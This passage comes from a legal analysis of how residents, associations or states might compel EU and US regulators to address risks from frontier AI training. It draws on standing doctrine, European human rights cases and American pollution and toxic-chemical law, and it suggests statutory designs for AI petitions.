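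The AI Act has produced a similar lapse. Andrews's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to publish guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. No government seems to have sued. The guidelines had little to do with frontier training. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the EU has since postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027.

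### Plaumann and the individual claimant

Suppose a resident of Lyon wants the Commission to test a frontier model before its developer trains a larger one. Under Article 265, private parties can complain only about a failure to address a binding act to them, and a decision to test the model would be addressed to the developer. In *T. Port* (1996), the Court of Justice relaxed this rule, allowing claimants to sue over an act meant for someone else if it would have concerned them "directly and individually". The resident would therefore have to meet the test for individual concern that the Court set in *Plaumann* (1963).

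Plaumann, a German fruit importer, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its import duty on clementines from outside the Community. The Court held that the decision did not concern Plaumann individually, because anyone could start a business importing clementines. A claimant must have attributes or circumstances that set her apart from everyone else, as if the decision had named her.

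Under *Plaumann*, the more people a danger affects, the harder it is for any one of them to sue. In *Carvalho v Parliament and Council* (2021), families from several countries asked the EU courts for deeper emission cuts. The Court of Justice accepted that climate change affects people differently but held that this did not distinguish the families enough. It also refused to relax the test even though they relied on fundamental rights. American courts, by contrast, accept that a concrete harm can count however many people share it. The resident of Lyon would almost certainly fail because the harm she fears would affect all of Europe.

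A 2009 treaty change removed the need to show individual concern when challenging some general rules, and a new compute threshold would be one of these rules. A member of the public would still have to show that the threshold directly changed her own legal position, but it would change the developer's position rather than hers.

Other claimants would do better:

- **A member state or the European Parliament** does not have to show any personal interest. In October 2021, the Parliament sued the Commission for not using its power to withhold money from governments that undermine the rule of law. The Commission began using it against Hungary the following April, and the case ended without a judgment. That is encouraging, since the power left the Commission a good deal of judgement.
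- **A downstream provider** that has complained can say that the Commission owes a reply to it in particular. It might win an answer but not a recall.
- **Someone refused a document** can challenge the refusal, because the Commission addressed it to her. A 2001 regulation gives anyone living in the EU a right to request the Commission's documents, so the resident of Lyon could ask for the notifications of training runs. The exceptions for commercial secrets would probably defeat most of the request.

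Environmental organisations, unlike AI safety organisations, have a special right to make EU bodies reconsider certain acts and omissions, which lets them avoid part of the *Plaumann* problem. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter in which several AI safety organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Such a general appeal probably would not count as a call to act under Article 265, because it does not identify a specific measure.

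No suit under Article 265 over frontier AI seems to have reached the EU courts by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found two pending cases that invoke the Act and believes they are the first. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI, and neither is about inaction.

### The duty to protect life

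The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including several outside the EU. Article 2 protects life, and Article 8 protects private and family life and the home. Unlike the U.S. Supreme Court, the European Court of Human Rights holds that governments must take reasonable steps against serious dangers they know about, even if someone else created them.

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried nearby slum dwellings and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, and held that states must regulate dangerous activities to protect the people those activities put at risk. If a European government ignored its own experts' warning about a particular AI system and people died, the victims' families could rely on this case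 without invoking climate law.

The Dutch Supreme Court's ruling in *Urgenda* (2019) supports claimants who want to prevent a disaster. The Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, and nearly 900 citizens sued the Netherlands in 2013 for cutting greenhouse gas emissions too slowly. The government argued that climate change was too general and distant a threat to fall under Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm is decades away. It also rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, because every country could say something similar.

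The judges based the size of the required cut on scientific reports and international agreements, under which developed countries needed to reduce emissions by 25 to 40 per cent between 1990 and 2020. They upheld an order for 25 per cent, the bottom of the range, and let the government choose the means. This answered the objection that defeated the young plaintiffs in *Juliana*, that a court would have to design the policy itself.

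### KlimaSeniorinnen

The claimants in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) made a similar argument to the European Court of Human Rights. They were an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who face a higher risk of dying in heatwaves, and four of its members. The Court rejected the four women's complaints but upheld the association's.

An individual must show that climate change exposes her to especially intense effects, and that she has a pressing need for protection because the state's measures are inadequate. The Court set this threshold very high to avoid letting the whole population sue. It accepted that heat had made the four women's lives worse, but found that they had not shown a critical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve.

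An association does not have to show that any member could meet that test. It must be lawfully established, exist to defend people's rights against climate change, and genuinely represent those affected. The Court reasoned that individuals can hardly fight such complex cases alone, and that future generations, who will bear most of the harm, cannot take part in today's politics. By contrast, American law normally requires an organisation suing for its members to identify one who could have sued alone.

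The Court then found a violation of Article 8 by 16 votes to one. It gave states little freedom over whether to set serious climate targets but a great deal over how to meet them. Switzerland had missed its earlier target and never set a proper limit on its remaining emissions.

### What a court would need before it applied this to AI

An association for people endangered by AI would be the obvious claimant, but the Strasbourg court has been reluctant to extend the standing it gave associations in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a climate case. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), which concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste near Naples, the Court denied standing to the associations that had joined the case, treating *KlimaSeniorinnen* as a response to the special features of climate change. It is therefore unlikely to grant associations standing in AI cases. A Dutch foundation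 could avoid this problem by suing in the Netherlands, because national law determines who has standing in national courts.

The claimant would also have to prove the danger. *Cannavacciuolo* helps because the Court found a violation of the right to life without requiring residents to prove that the waste had caused any particular illness, but in that case the waste was already in the ground. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to hear their objections to its new licence. The Court ruled against them by 12 votes to eight because they had not shown a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. Later cases have softened that approach, but it could still be an obstacle to claims about frontier training, where most people also fear a small chance of a vast accident.

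*Urgenda* rested on scientific findings that governments had formally accepted. The closest counterpart for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 countries supported. Its first edition, in January 2025, reported that experts disagreed widely about whether people might lose control of AI. Officials' statements may help show that governments know of some risk. Virkkunen warned in October that future models might help develop biological weapons, according to cash.ch, though she also suggested that companies' talk of extreme danger could be marketing.

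Judges would then need a standard to hold the government to, and there is no agreed figure for AI comparable to the 25 per cent in *Urgenda*. A careful claimant would therefore ask for procedural measures: a public assessment of the risk, an authority with power to inspect large training runs, and a duty to explain any decision not to use that power. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI offers some support, because it requires its parties to have measures for assessing and reducing risks to human rights. But it largely leaves the choice of measures to them and does not create a court where individuals can bring claims.

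Choosing a defendant is also difficult. The EU has not joined the Convention, so nobody can sue the Commission in Strasbourg. An applicant could sue France there, but France would reply that only the Commission can enforce the AI Act against frontier developers. The Court held in *Matthews v. United Kingdom* (1999) that states remain responsible after handing powers to the EU, which partly rebuts this defence. The United Kingdom might be a better target, since it belongs to the Convention, has left the EU and is home to Google DeepMind, a leading developer. Most other frontier companies direct their training from the United States. A European government can restrict those companies' sales to its own residents but cannot inspect a data centre in the United States.

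Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, thought his colleagues had stretched the Convention beyond what its text or earlier cases could support. Critics of an AI ruling would add that elected governments should weigh a disputed risk against benefits such as new medicines or better public services. This objection is strong against an order to stop training but weaker against an order to assess the danger and publish the result, because a government could comply and still decide to let the training continue.

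No human rights ruling on frontier training seems to exist yet, and getting one would take years. A claimant would have to go through the national courts before the European Court of Human Rights would hear the case. The Swiss women who challenged their government's climate policy first petitioned it in November 2016 and won in April 2024. Two months later, both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough on climate.

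## Where the comparison with pollution regulation breaks down

The Ohio resident has borrowed most of her arguments from pollution cases, and the two problems do have a lot in common. A developer that trains a model in Texas keeps the profits, while people who never agreed to the training run bear part of the risk. They can't escape it by moving house or refusing to buy the product. Any serious damage the model causes won't stop at the Texas border, so no state can deal with the problem alone. The Commerce Department has some power to act and has preferred voluntary promises from industry, as the EPA did when it refused to regulate greenhouse gases in 2003.

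This is a good argument for passing a new law, but judges have to apply existing law. The pollution cases depended on features of pollution and pollution law that mostly have no counterpart in AI. Some of these differences would defeat a legal claim about training runs, others only make it harder to win, and one may help.

### A finding that creates a duty

The most damaging difference is that no AI statute has a provision like the Clean Air Act's, which requires the EPA to regulate vehicle emissions once it finds them dangerous. Even if the Commerce Department published a report concluding that the next generation of training runs endangers everyone in the country, no federal law would require it to act, so a claim copied from the climate petitioners would fail.

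Even a duty of that kind can disappear. In December 2009, two years after losing in the Supreme Court, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases threatened the health and welfare of current and future generations. The D.C. Circuit upheld this endangerment finding in 2012, and the finding supported vehicle standards under three successive administrations before the EPA repealed it, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026).

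On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, along with every greenhouse-gas standard for road vehicles. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) explains that without the finding the agency has no authority to set such standards, so manufacturers no longer have to control or measure these emissions. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that the repeal did not change other rules, including greenhouse-gas limits on power plants and the Transportation Department's fuel-economy standards.

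The EPA's main argument was a legal one, that on the "best reading" of the Clean Air Act, Congress had never authorised vehicle standards aimed at global climate change. It cited *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright* in support. Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February, and a coalition that included 24 states followed on 19 March. In April, 16 groups also petitioned the EPA to reconsider, and the parties asked the court to put off the main arguments while the agency did so. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation, complained in mid-August that the court had still set no timetable for those arguments. On 5 October a panel refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs challenged it, according to Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment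 Finding* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled on the repeal itself by early December.

The EPA will probably struggle in the D.C. Circuit, which must follow the Supreme Court's 2007 decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls the agency's attempts to get around that decision "wholly unpersuasive", partly because *Loper Bright* expressly left earlier rulings on the meaning of statutes in force. This criticism is more credible because it comes from someone who sympathises with the EPA's reading of the Act and once defended it in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Supreme Court is harder to predict, since three of the 2007 dissenters are still on the Court but none of the five justices in the majority is (Nilsen, 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*).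 If the Court adopted the EPA's reading, only Congress could restore the duty.

A trigger like this one would still be worth including in an AI law. The finding lasted 16 years, and the Trump administration took almost 13 months to repeal it. The administration published a proposal, took public comments and gave detailed reasons that opponents could immediately challenge in court. President Trump, by contrast, ended the AI reporting order with a signature on his first day in office, which gave nobody grounds to sue.

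### Counting operations instead of tonnes

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whatever its source, and scientists can convert a tonne of another greenhouse gas, such as methane, into its equivalent in carbon dioxide. A rule that cuts emissions therefore cuts the cause of the harm. The arithmetic operations in a training run do no harm themselves, and regulators count them only because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models.

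Two models from 2024 show how loose that link has become. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later, trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens but used only 37 billion of its parameters for each one. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives:

Llama 3.1: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

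DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The Chinese model matched or beat the American one on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own report, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the operations. The American model's training run was well above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, while the Chinese model's was well below it.

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the operations needed for a given level of performance halve about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If that pace has held, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Commerce proposed its reporting rule in September 2024 would take about 10^25 in December 2026:

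10^26 ÷ 2^(27/8) ≈ 10^25

A regulator would have had to cut the threshold tenfold to keep covering models of the same ability. Meanwhile, the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, a level that probably no model had reached before GPT-4 in 2023. Counting training operations also leaves out the operations a model uses when it answers questions, and developers now improve results by letting models work on an answer for longer.

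None of this defeats the resident's legal argument, because agencies often use rough proxies and a judge asks only whether the choice is reasonable. But these differences do give the department an honest reason to refuse her petition, and they affect how Congress should write a law. The Clean Air Act requires certain permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those thresholds suit soot but are very low for carbon dioxide, so the EPA raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an agency may not replace a number Congress has written into a statute. If Congress wrote 10^26 into an AI law without letting the regulator change it, only Congress could change the number later.

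### Damage that has not happened yet

Greenhouse gases cause gradual damage that scientists can observe, and cutting emissions at any time does some good. The most common fear about frontier training, by contrast, is of a sudden, unprecedented disaster that may never happen.

This has less effect than one might expect on when an agency may regulate. In the early 1970s the EPA ordered oil companies to reduce the lead in petrol, although nobody could prove that car exhaust alone had made anyone ill. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976). It reasoned that danger depends on both the chance of harm and its severity, so the agency could act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm". The next year Congress endorsed this approach by amending the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger people. Under an AI law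 with the same wording, a small chance of a catastrophe could be enough for an agency to regulate.

The agency would still need evidence of that chance. In *Ethyl*, doctors already knew that lead was poisonous and could measure it in people's blood. In the 1980 benzene case, the Supreme Court was stricter and struck down a workplace limit because the agency had not first found that existing exposures posed a significant risk. The 2026 intrusions prove that AI agents can break into computers, but nobody can use them to calculate the chance of something a million times worse. An official asked to make an endangerment finding about training runs could say, perhaps sincerely, that the uncertainty was too great to judge. The 2007 decision allows that answer if the agency explains it.

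So the difference weakens a claim on the merits without defeating it, and does far more damage to standing.

### Many emitters and few developers

No single emitter causes climate change. In 2004 several states sued five electricity producers that they described as the largest sources of carbon dioxide in the country, and the five together accounted for about 2.5 per cent of the world's man-made emissions. By contrast, a handful of companies carry out most of the largest AI training runs, and a single run might cause the harm people fear.

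This may help a claimant with redressability. Suppose there are five frontier developers and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If American rules halved the risk at three of them, the total would fall by nearly a third:

without the rules: 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

with the rules: 1 − (0.995^3 × 0.99^2) ≈ 3.5%

Halving the emissions of all five electricity producers would have cut the world total by only 1.25 per cent, whereas a rule that binds a few AI companies could remove a large share of the risk. The probabilities are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values.

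One developer's precautions could also remove none of the risk. The calculation assumes that they don't affect what other developers do. A tonne of carbon dioxide that a car doesn't emit stays out of the air unless someone else burns the fuel, but if an American company doesn't start a training run, a rival may build the same model six months later. If the danger comes from what the model can do, stopping one company changes only who builds it first and perhaps when.

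The government would rely heavily on this point. The groups that asked the EPA to reconsider its repeal object that the agency called cutting emissions from American cars "futile", and officials could say the same about AI rules while China keeps training models. The argument that succeeded in 2007, that a partial remedy is still a remedy, works here only if the court's order would reduce the total risk.

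The answer therefore depends on what the resident asks for. If she wants developers to isolate their models and protect the weights, each company that complies is less likely to have an accident, whatever its rivals do. But if she wants training runs stopped, she has to show that other developers won't take their place. Climate claimants had an easier task, because every tonne of emissions adds to warming.

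### Permits, public reports and citizen suits

American pollution laws let private citizens help enforce them. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and it must measure its discharges and report the results. Anyone can compare those reports with the permit and sue the factory for exceeding it. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which governs industrial chemicals, also lets citizens sue companies that break the rules, and the EPA if it fails to perform a mandatory duty. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a claimant must normally give 60 days' notice before suing, cannot sue a company that the government is already diligently prosecuting, and may recover her legal costs.

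Congress also passed an emergency planning law in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The law requires many factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they have released, and the EPA publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting rules don't limit releases, but the first figures embarrassed some companies into promising large cuts. Reported releases fell by more than 40 per cent over the first decade, though companies measure their own releases and part of the fall may not have been real.

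Nothing comparable exists for AI. A developer needs no federal permit for a training run, no public database lists the runs, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their AI laws. A citizen suit against a developer in federal court would therefore fail, but this does not affect a suit against an agency under the APA.

Even with a statute, citizens can fail to get into court. The 1986 law required Chicago Steel and Pickling Company to file reports, the first of them due in 1988, but by 1995 the company had filed none. That year, Citizens for a Better Environment gave notice that it would sue. The company promptly filed all the overdue forms, and the group sued anyway.

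In *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, Scalia (1998) wrote for the Supreme Court that the environmental group had no standing because nothing it asked for would repair its injury. The fines would go to the Treasury, and a declaration that the company had broken the law was worthless because nobody disputed it. The "psychic satisfaction" of seeing a wrongdoer punished did not count either. The group also asked to inspect the company's records and receive copies of its future reports. Environmental Law Reporter's *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Env't* notes that these would have been a proper remedy for a continuing or imminent violation, but the group had not alleged one.

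Unfortunately, the rule lets a company hide its releases for seven years and then escape a citizen suit by filing the forms in the week it gets caught. The Court softened this in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), which let residents near a polluted river seek fines for violations that were still going on when they sued, because fines discourage future violations. Only Congress can fix the problem for violations that are entirely in the past. Hecker (1998), in *EPCRA Citizen Suits After Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, explored what Congress could do. One option is to give the claimant a share of the fine, since the Supreme Court held in 2000 that a person who sues for a share of money owed to the government has standing.

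*Steel Co.* would be an even bigger problem for a law on training runs, because a run can end quickly. The 3 × 10^26 run in the earlier example lasts 87 days. Suppose the law required the developer to file a public notice before starting, and it didn't. A citizen who learned of the run on day 30 and gave 60 days' notice of a lawsuit could sue on day 90, three days after the run ended. By then the developer could have filed the missing notice. A law on AI would need a much shorter notice period for lawsuits, or none, and a reward for the claimant.

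### Secrecy

Pollution laws give companies unusually little room for secrecy. The Clean Air Act lets a company keep its trade secrets confidential but makes its emission data public, even if a competitor could learn something from it. A company that claims a trade secret in the Toxics Release Inventory can withhold the exact name of a chemical but not the amount released. The Defense Production Act, which would govern the resident's reporting rule, instead lets developers ask for their reports to stay confidential.

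AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than most polluters, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product. But Congress could protect such secrets and still make the size of a training run public, as it does with emission data.

National security is the more serious obstacle. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), a peace group wanted the Navy to publish an environmental study of storing nuclear weapons near Honolulu, but the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there. The Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish a study and that courts could not review whether it had complied with the law, because that depended on secret information. A claim about a training run for the armed forces would probably end the same way. For commercial runs, secrecy mostly limits what the public can read and does not prevent a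 court from reviewing an agency's refusal.

The Toxic Substances Control Act already contains a better compromise. The EPA must waive a requirement of the Act if the President determines that the waiver is necessary for national defence, but the agency must keep a written record of the reasons, which a judge may read in private.

### Nuisance suits where Congress has not legislated

The states that sued the five electricity producers in 2004 relied on public nuisance, an old judge-made rule against unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, rather than on a statute. Federal courts had long applied their own version of the rule to pollution that crosses state lines. The plaintiffs, who included New York City and three land trusts, wanted to cap each producer's carbon dioxide emissions and lower the cap every year, according to Justia's *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut*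 (2011).

The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) split evenly on whether courts could hear the case, which left in place the appeals court's ruling that they could. It then ruled unanimously against the plaintiffs. A federal statute displaces federal judge-made law if it "speaks directly" to the question, and the Clean Air Act did so by giving the EPA power over emissions from power plants. The EPA had not yet set any limits for those plants, but Justice Ginsburg wrote that this made no difference because Congress had given the decision to the agency.

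No federal statute directly addresses the dangers of training runs, so this obstacle does not exist for AI, but others remain. Since 1938 federal courts have been able to make common law on only a few subjects. Interstate pollution is one of them, because no state should be the judge in its own dispute with a neighbour. A court would have to extend that exception to software. It would also have to decide what precautions a developer must take, and Ginsburg warned that judges lack an agency's scientific and technical resources for that sort of work. I doubt the present Supreme Court would agree to do it.

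State nuisance law is the more realistic option, and the San Francisco non-profits and Florida have already chosen it. Cooley's *U.S. Supreme Court Bars Federal Nuisance Claims Against Large Stationary Sources* explains that the 2011 decision did not settle whether the Clean Air Act overrides such claims, because the parties had not argued the point. Federal statutes displace state law less easily than federal common law.

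Industry has noticed that a federal statute can protect it from state laws and lawsuits. According to Nilsen, major oil groups did not push to repeal the endangerment finding, partly because they feared that conflicting state laws and many nuisance suits would follow. If the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no power over greenhouse gases from cars, it is harder to argue that the Act stops anyone else from dealing with them.

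AI companies may want a federal law for the same reason. A bill that says Commerce "may" regulate training runs and also overrides state law would be risky for claimants, because Commerce could do nothing while the companies used the statute to defeat state nuisance suits.

### The citizen petition for toxic chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act is a better model for an AI law than the Clean Air Act. It lets any person petition the EPA for a rule on a chemical. The EPA must grant or deny the petition within 90 days and publish its reasons for a denial. If it denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue. The judge then decides the question afresh, which almost no other federal law provides for. If the petitioner proves that the chemical probably presents an "unreasonable risk", leaving costs aside, the judge must order the EPA to start making a rule.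 The judge may let the EPA wait only if it is short of resources and already dealing with greater risks.

The main test of this procedure concerns fluoride in drinking water. In November 2016 Food & Water Watch and other groups petitioned the EPA to ban adding it. The EPA refused in February 2017, and the groups sued in San Francisco. Judge Edward Chen held a seven-day trial in June 2020 but did not decide the case. He waited for the National Toxicology Program, a federal body, to review the research, and then held a second trial.

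Chen ruled for the groups on 24 September 2024. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2024) sets out his reasoning, which did not require proof that fluoridated water harms anyone. The EPA's own methods call for a safety margin between the level at which a chemical is hazardous and the level that people consume. Chen took 4 milligrams per litre as a very cautious estimate of the hazardous level, since studies consistently linked it to lower IQ in children. The EPA's normal margin is a factor of 10:

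4 mg/L ÷ 10 = 0.4 mg/L

American tap water with added fluoride normally contains 0.7 milligrams per litre, which Chen found was too much. He thought a safety margin of 100 was more appropriate, which would make the safe level 0.04 milligrams per litre. He found the risk unreasonable because the harm was serious and more than two million pregnant women and babies were exposed. The EPA had to respond, but Chen let it choose how, from a warning label to a ban.

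The Ninth Circuit set the decision aside 20 months later, on 21 May 2026, in a ruling attached to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Judges are supposed to decide cases on the evidence the parties present, but Chen had insisted on waiting for a report that both sides had agreed not to use, even though both had asked him to rule on the first trial. The appeals court told him to decide again using only the 2020 record. It did not dispute his view of the science, and its ruling sets no precedent, as E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* points out.

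The appeals court also sent back the question of standing. Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling That Typical Levels of Drinking Water* reports the EPA's argument that the only relevant claimant's water naturally contains fluoride, so a ban on adding it would not help her. Justice Kagan gave the groups until 18 October to seek Supreme Court review, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Ten years after the petition, there is still no final order requiring the EPA to make a rule.

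A petitioner who wins a rule may still lose it in court. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's near-ban on the solvent methylene chloride, issued under the same "unreasonable risk" standard. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026) reports that the court faulted the EPA for judging the chemical as a whole instead of use by use, and for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment. The court also required the agency to weigh benefits and economic effects when choosing restrictions, although costs play no part in deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

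### What an AI law could borrow

The resident would probably fail to prove her case under a law that simply replaced "chemical substance" with "training run". She would have to show that a training run more likely than not posed an unreasonable risk. Judge Chen had a federal review of 72 studies of people exposed to fluoride, but nobody has studied people exposed to a superhuman AI system.

The Act has a second, easier standard for petitions that seek a rule requiring companies to test a chemical. The petitioner must show that the EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, and that the chemical either "may present" an unreasonable risk or reaches people or the environment in substantial quantities. She doesn't have to prove that the chemical is dangerous. This standard suits AI much better, because most experts who disagree about the danger of frontier models would at least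 agree that nobody understands them well enough.

The easier test does not seem to cover petitions for reporting rules. According to a post on LexBlog, the Act appears to make such a petitioner prove the unreasonable risk first, even though companies' reports might be the only evidence of it. Another LexBlog post describes a dispute over whether someone who wants to amend an existing rule, rather than get a new one, is entitled to a fresh decision. Congress could avoid both problems with brief statutory language.

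| Subject | Toxic Substances Control Act | A version for training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's answer | Within 90 days, with published reasons for a denial | The same |
| Proof for a testing rule | Too little information, and a possible unreasonable risk or wide exposure | The same, without the alternative of wide exposure |
| Proof for a reporting rule | Apparently an unreasonable risk | The easier test |
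| Proof for restrictions | An unreasonable risk, more likely than not | The same, but counting severity as well as probability |
| What the agency assesses | Each use separately, in the Fifth Circuit's view | The model as a whole, because it has no fixed list of uses |
| New evidence in court | Partly unsettled | Allowed up to a fixed date before trial |
| Order | Start making a rule; the agency chooses its content | The same, with a deadline for the final rule |

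The row on new evidence matters more for AI than for fluoride. Fluoride's effects on children's teeth and brains have not changed since 2020, but a judge deciding a case about frontier models on a record from 2020 would be considering GPT-3. A cut-off shortly before trial would keep the evidence reasonably fresh while preventing the judge from repeatedly delaying a decision to wait for the next report.

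A fair objection to giving judges this power is that they have no training in machine learning, and different judges might reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of model. I worry less about this for testing and reporting rules than for restrictions, because a mistaken ban could do much more harm than a mistaken order to test a model, which wastes money and some time. Congress could let judges decide afresh only on testing and reporting rules and keep ordinary, deferential review for the rest.

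No version of the procedure would be fast enough to stop a particular run. If an agency took its full 90 days to answer a petition, an 87-day run that began the day the petition was received would already be over. A petitioner would have to ask for a rule on all future runs above a certain size. She would also still need standing, which Congress cannot give her by creating a right to petition. The fluoride groups are still arguing about standing, even though they had fresh review, a trial judge who agreed with them and, in many cases, fluoride in their own tap water.
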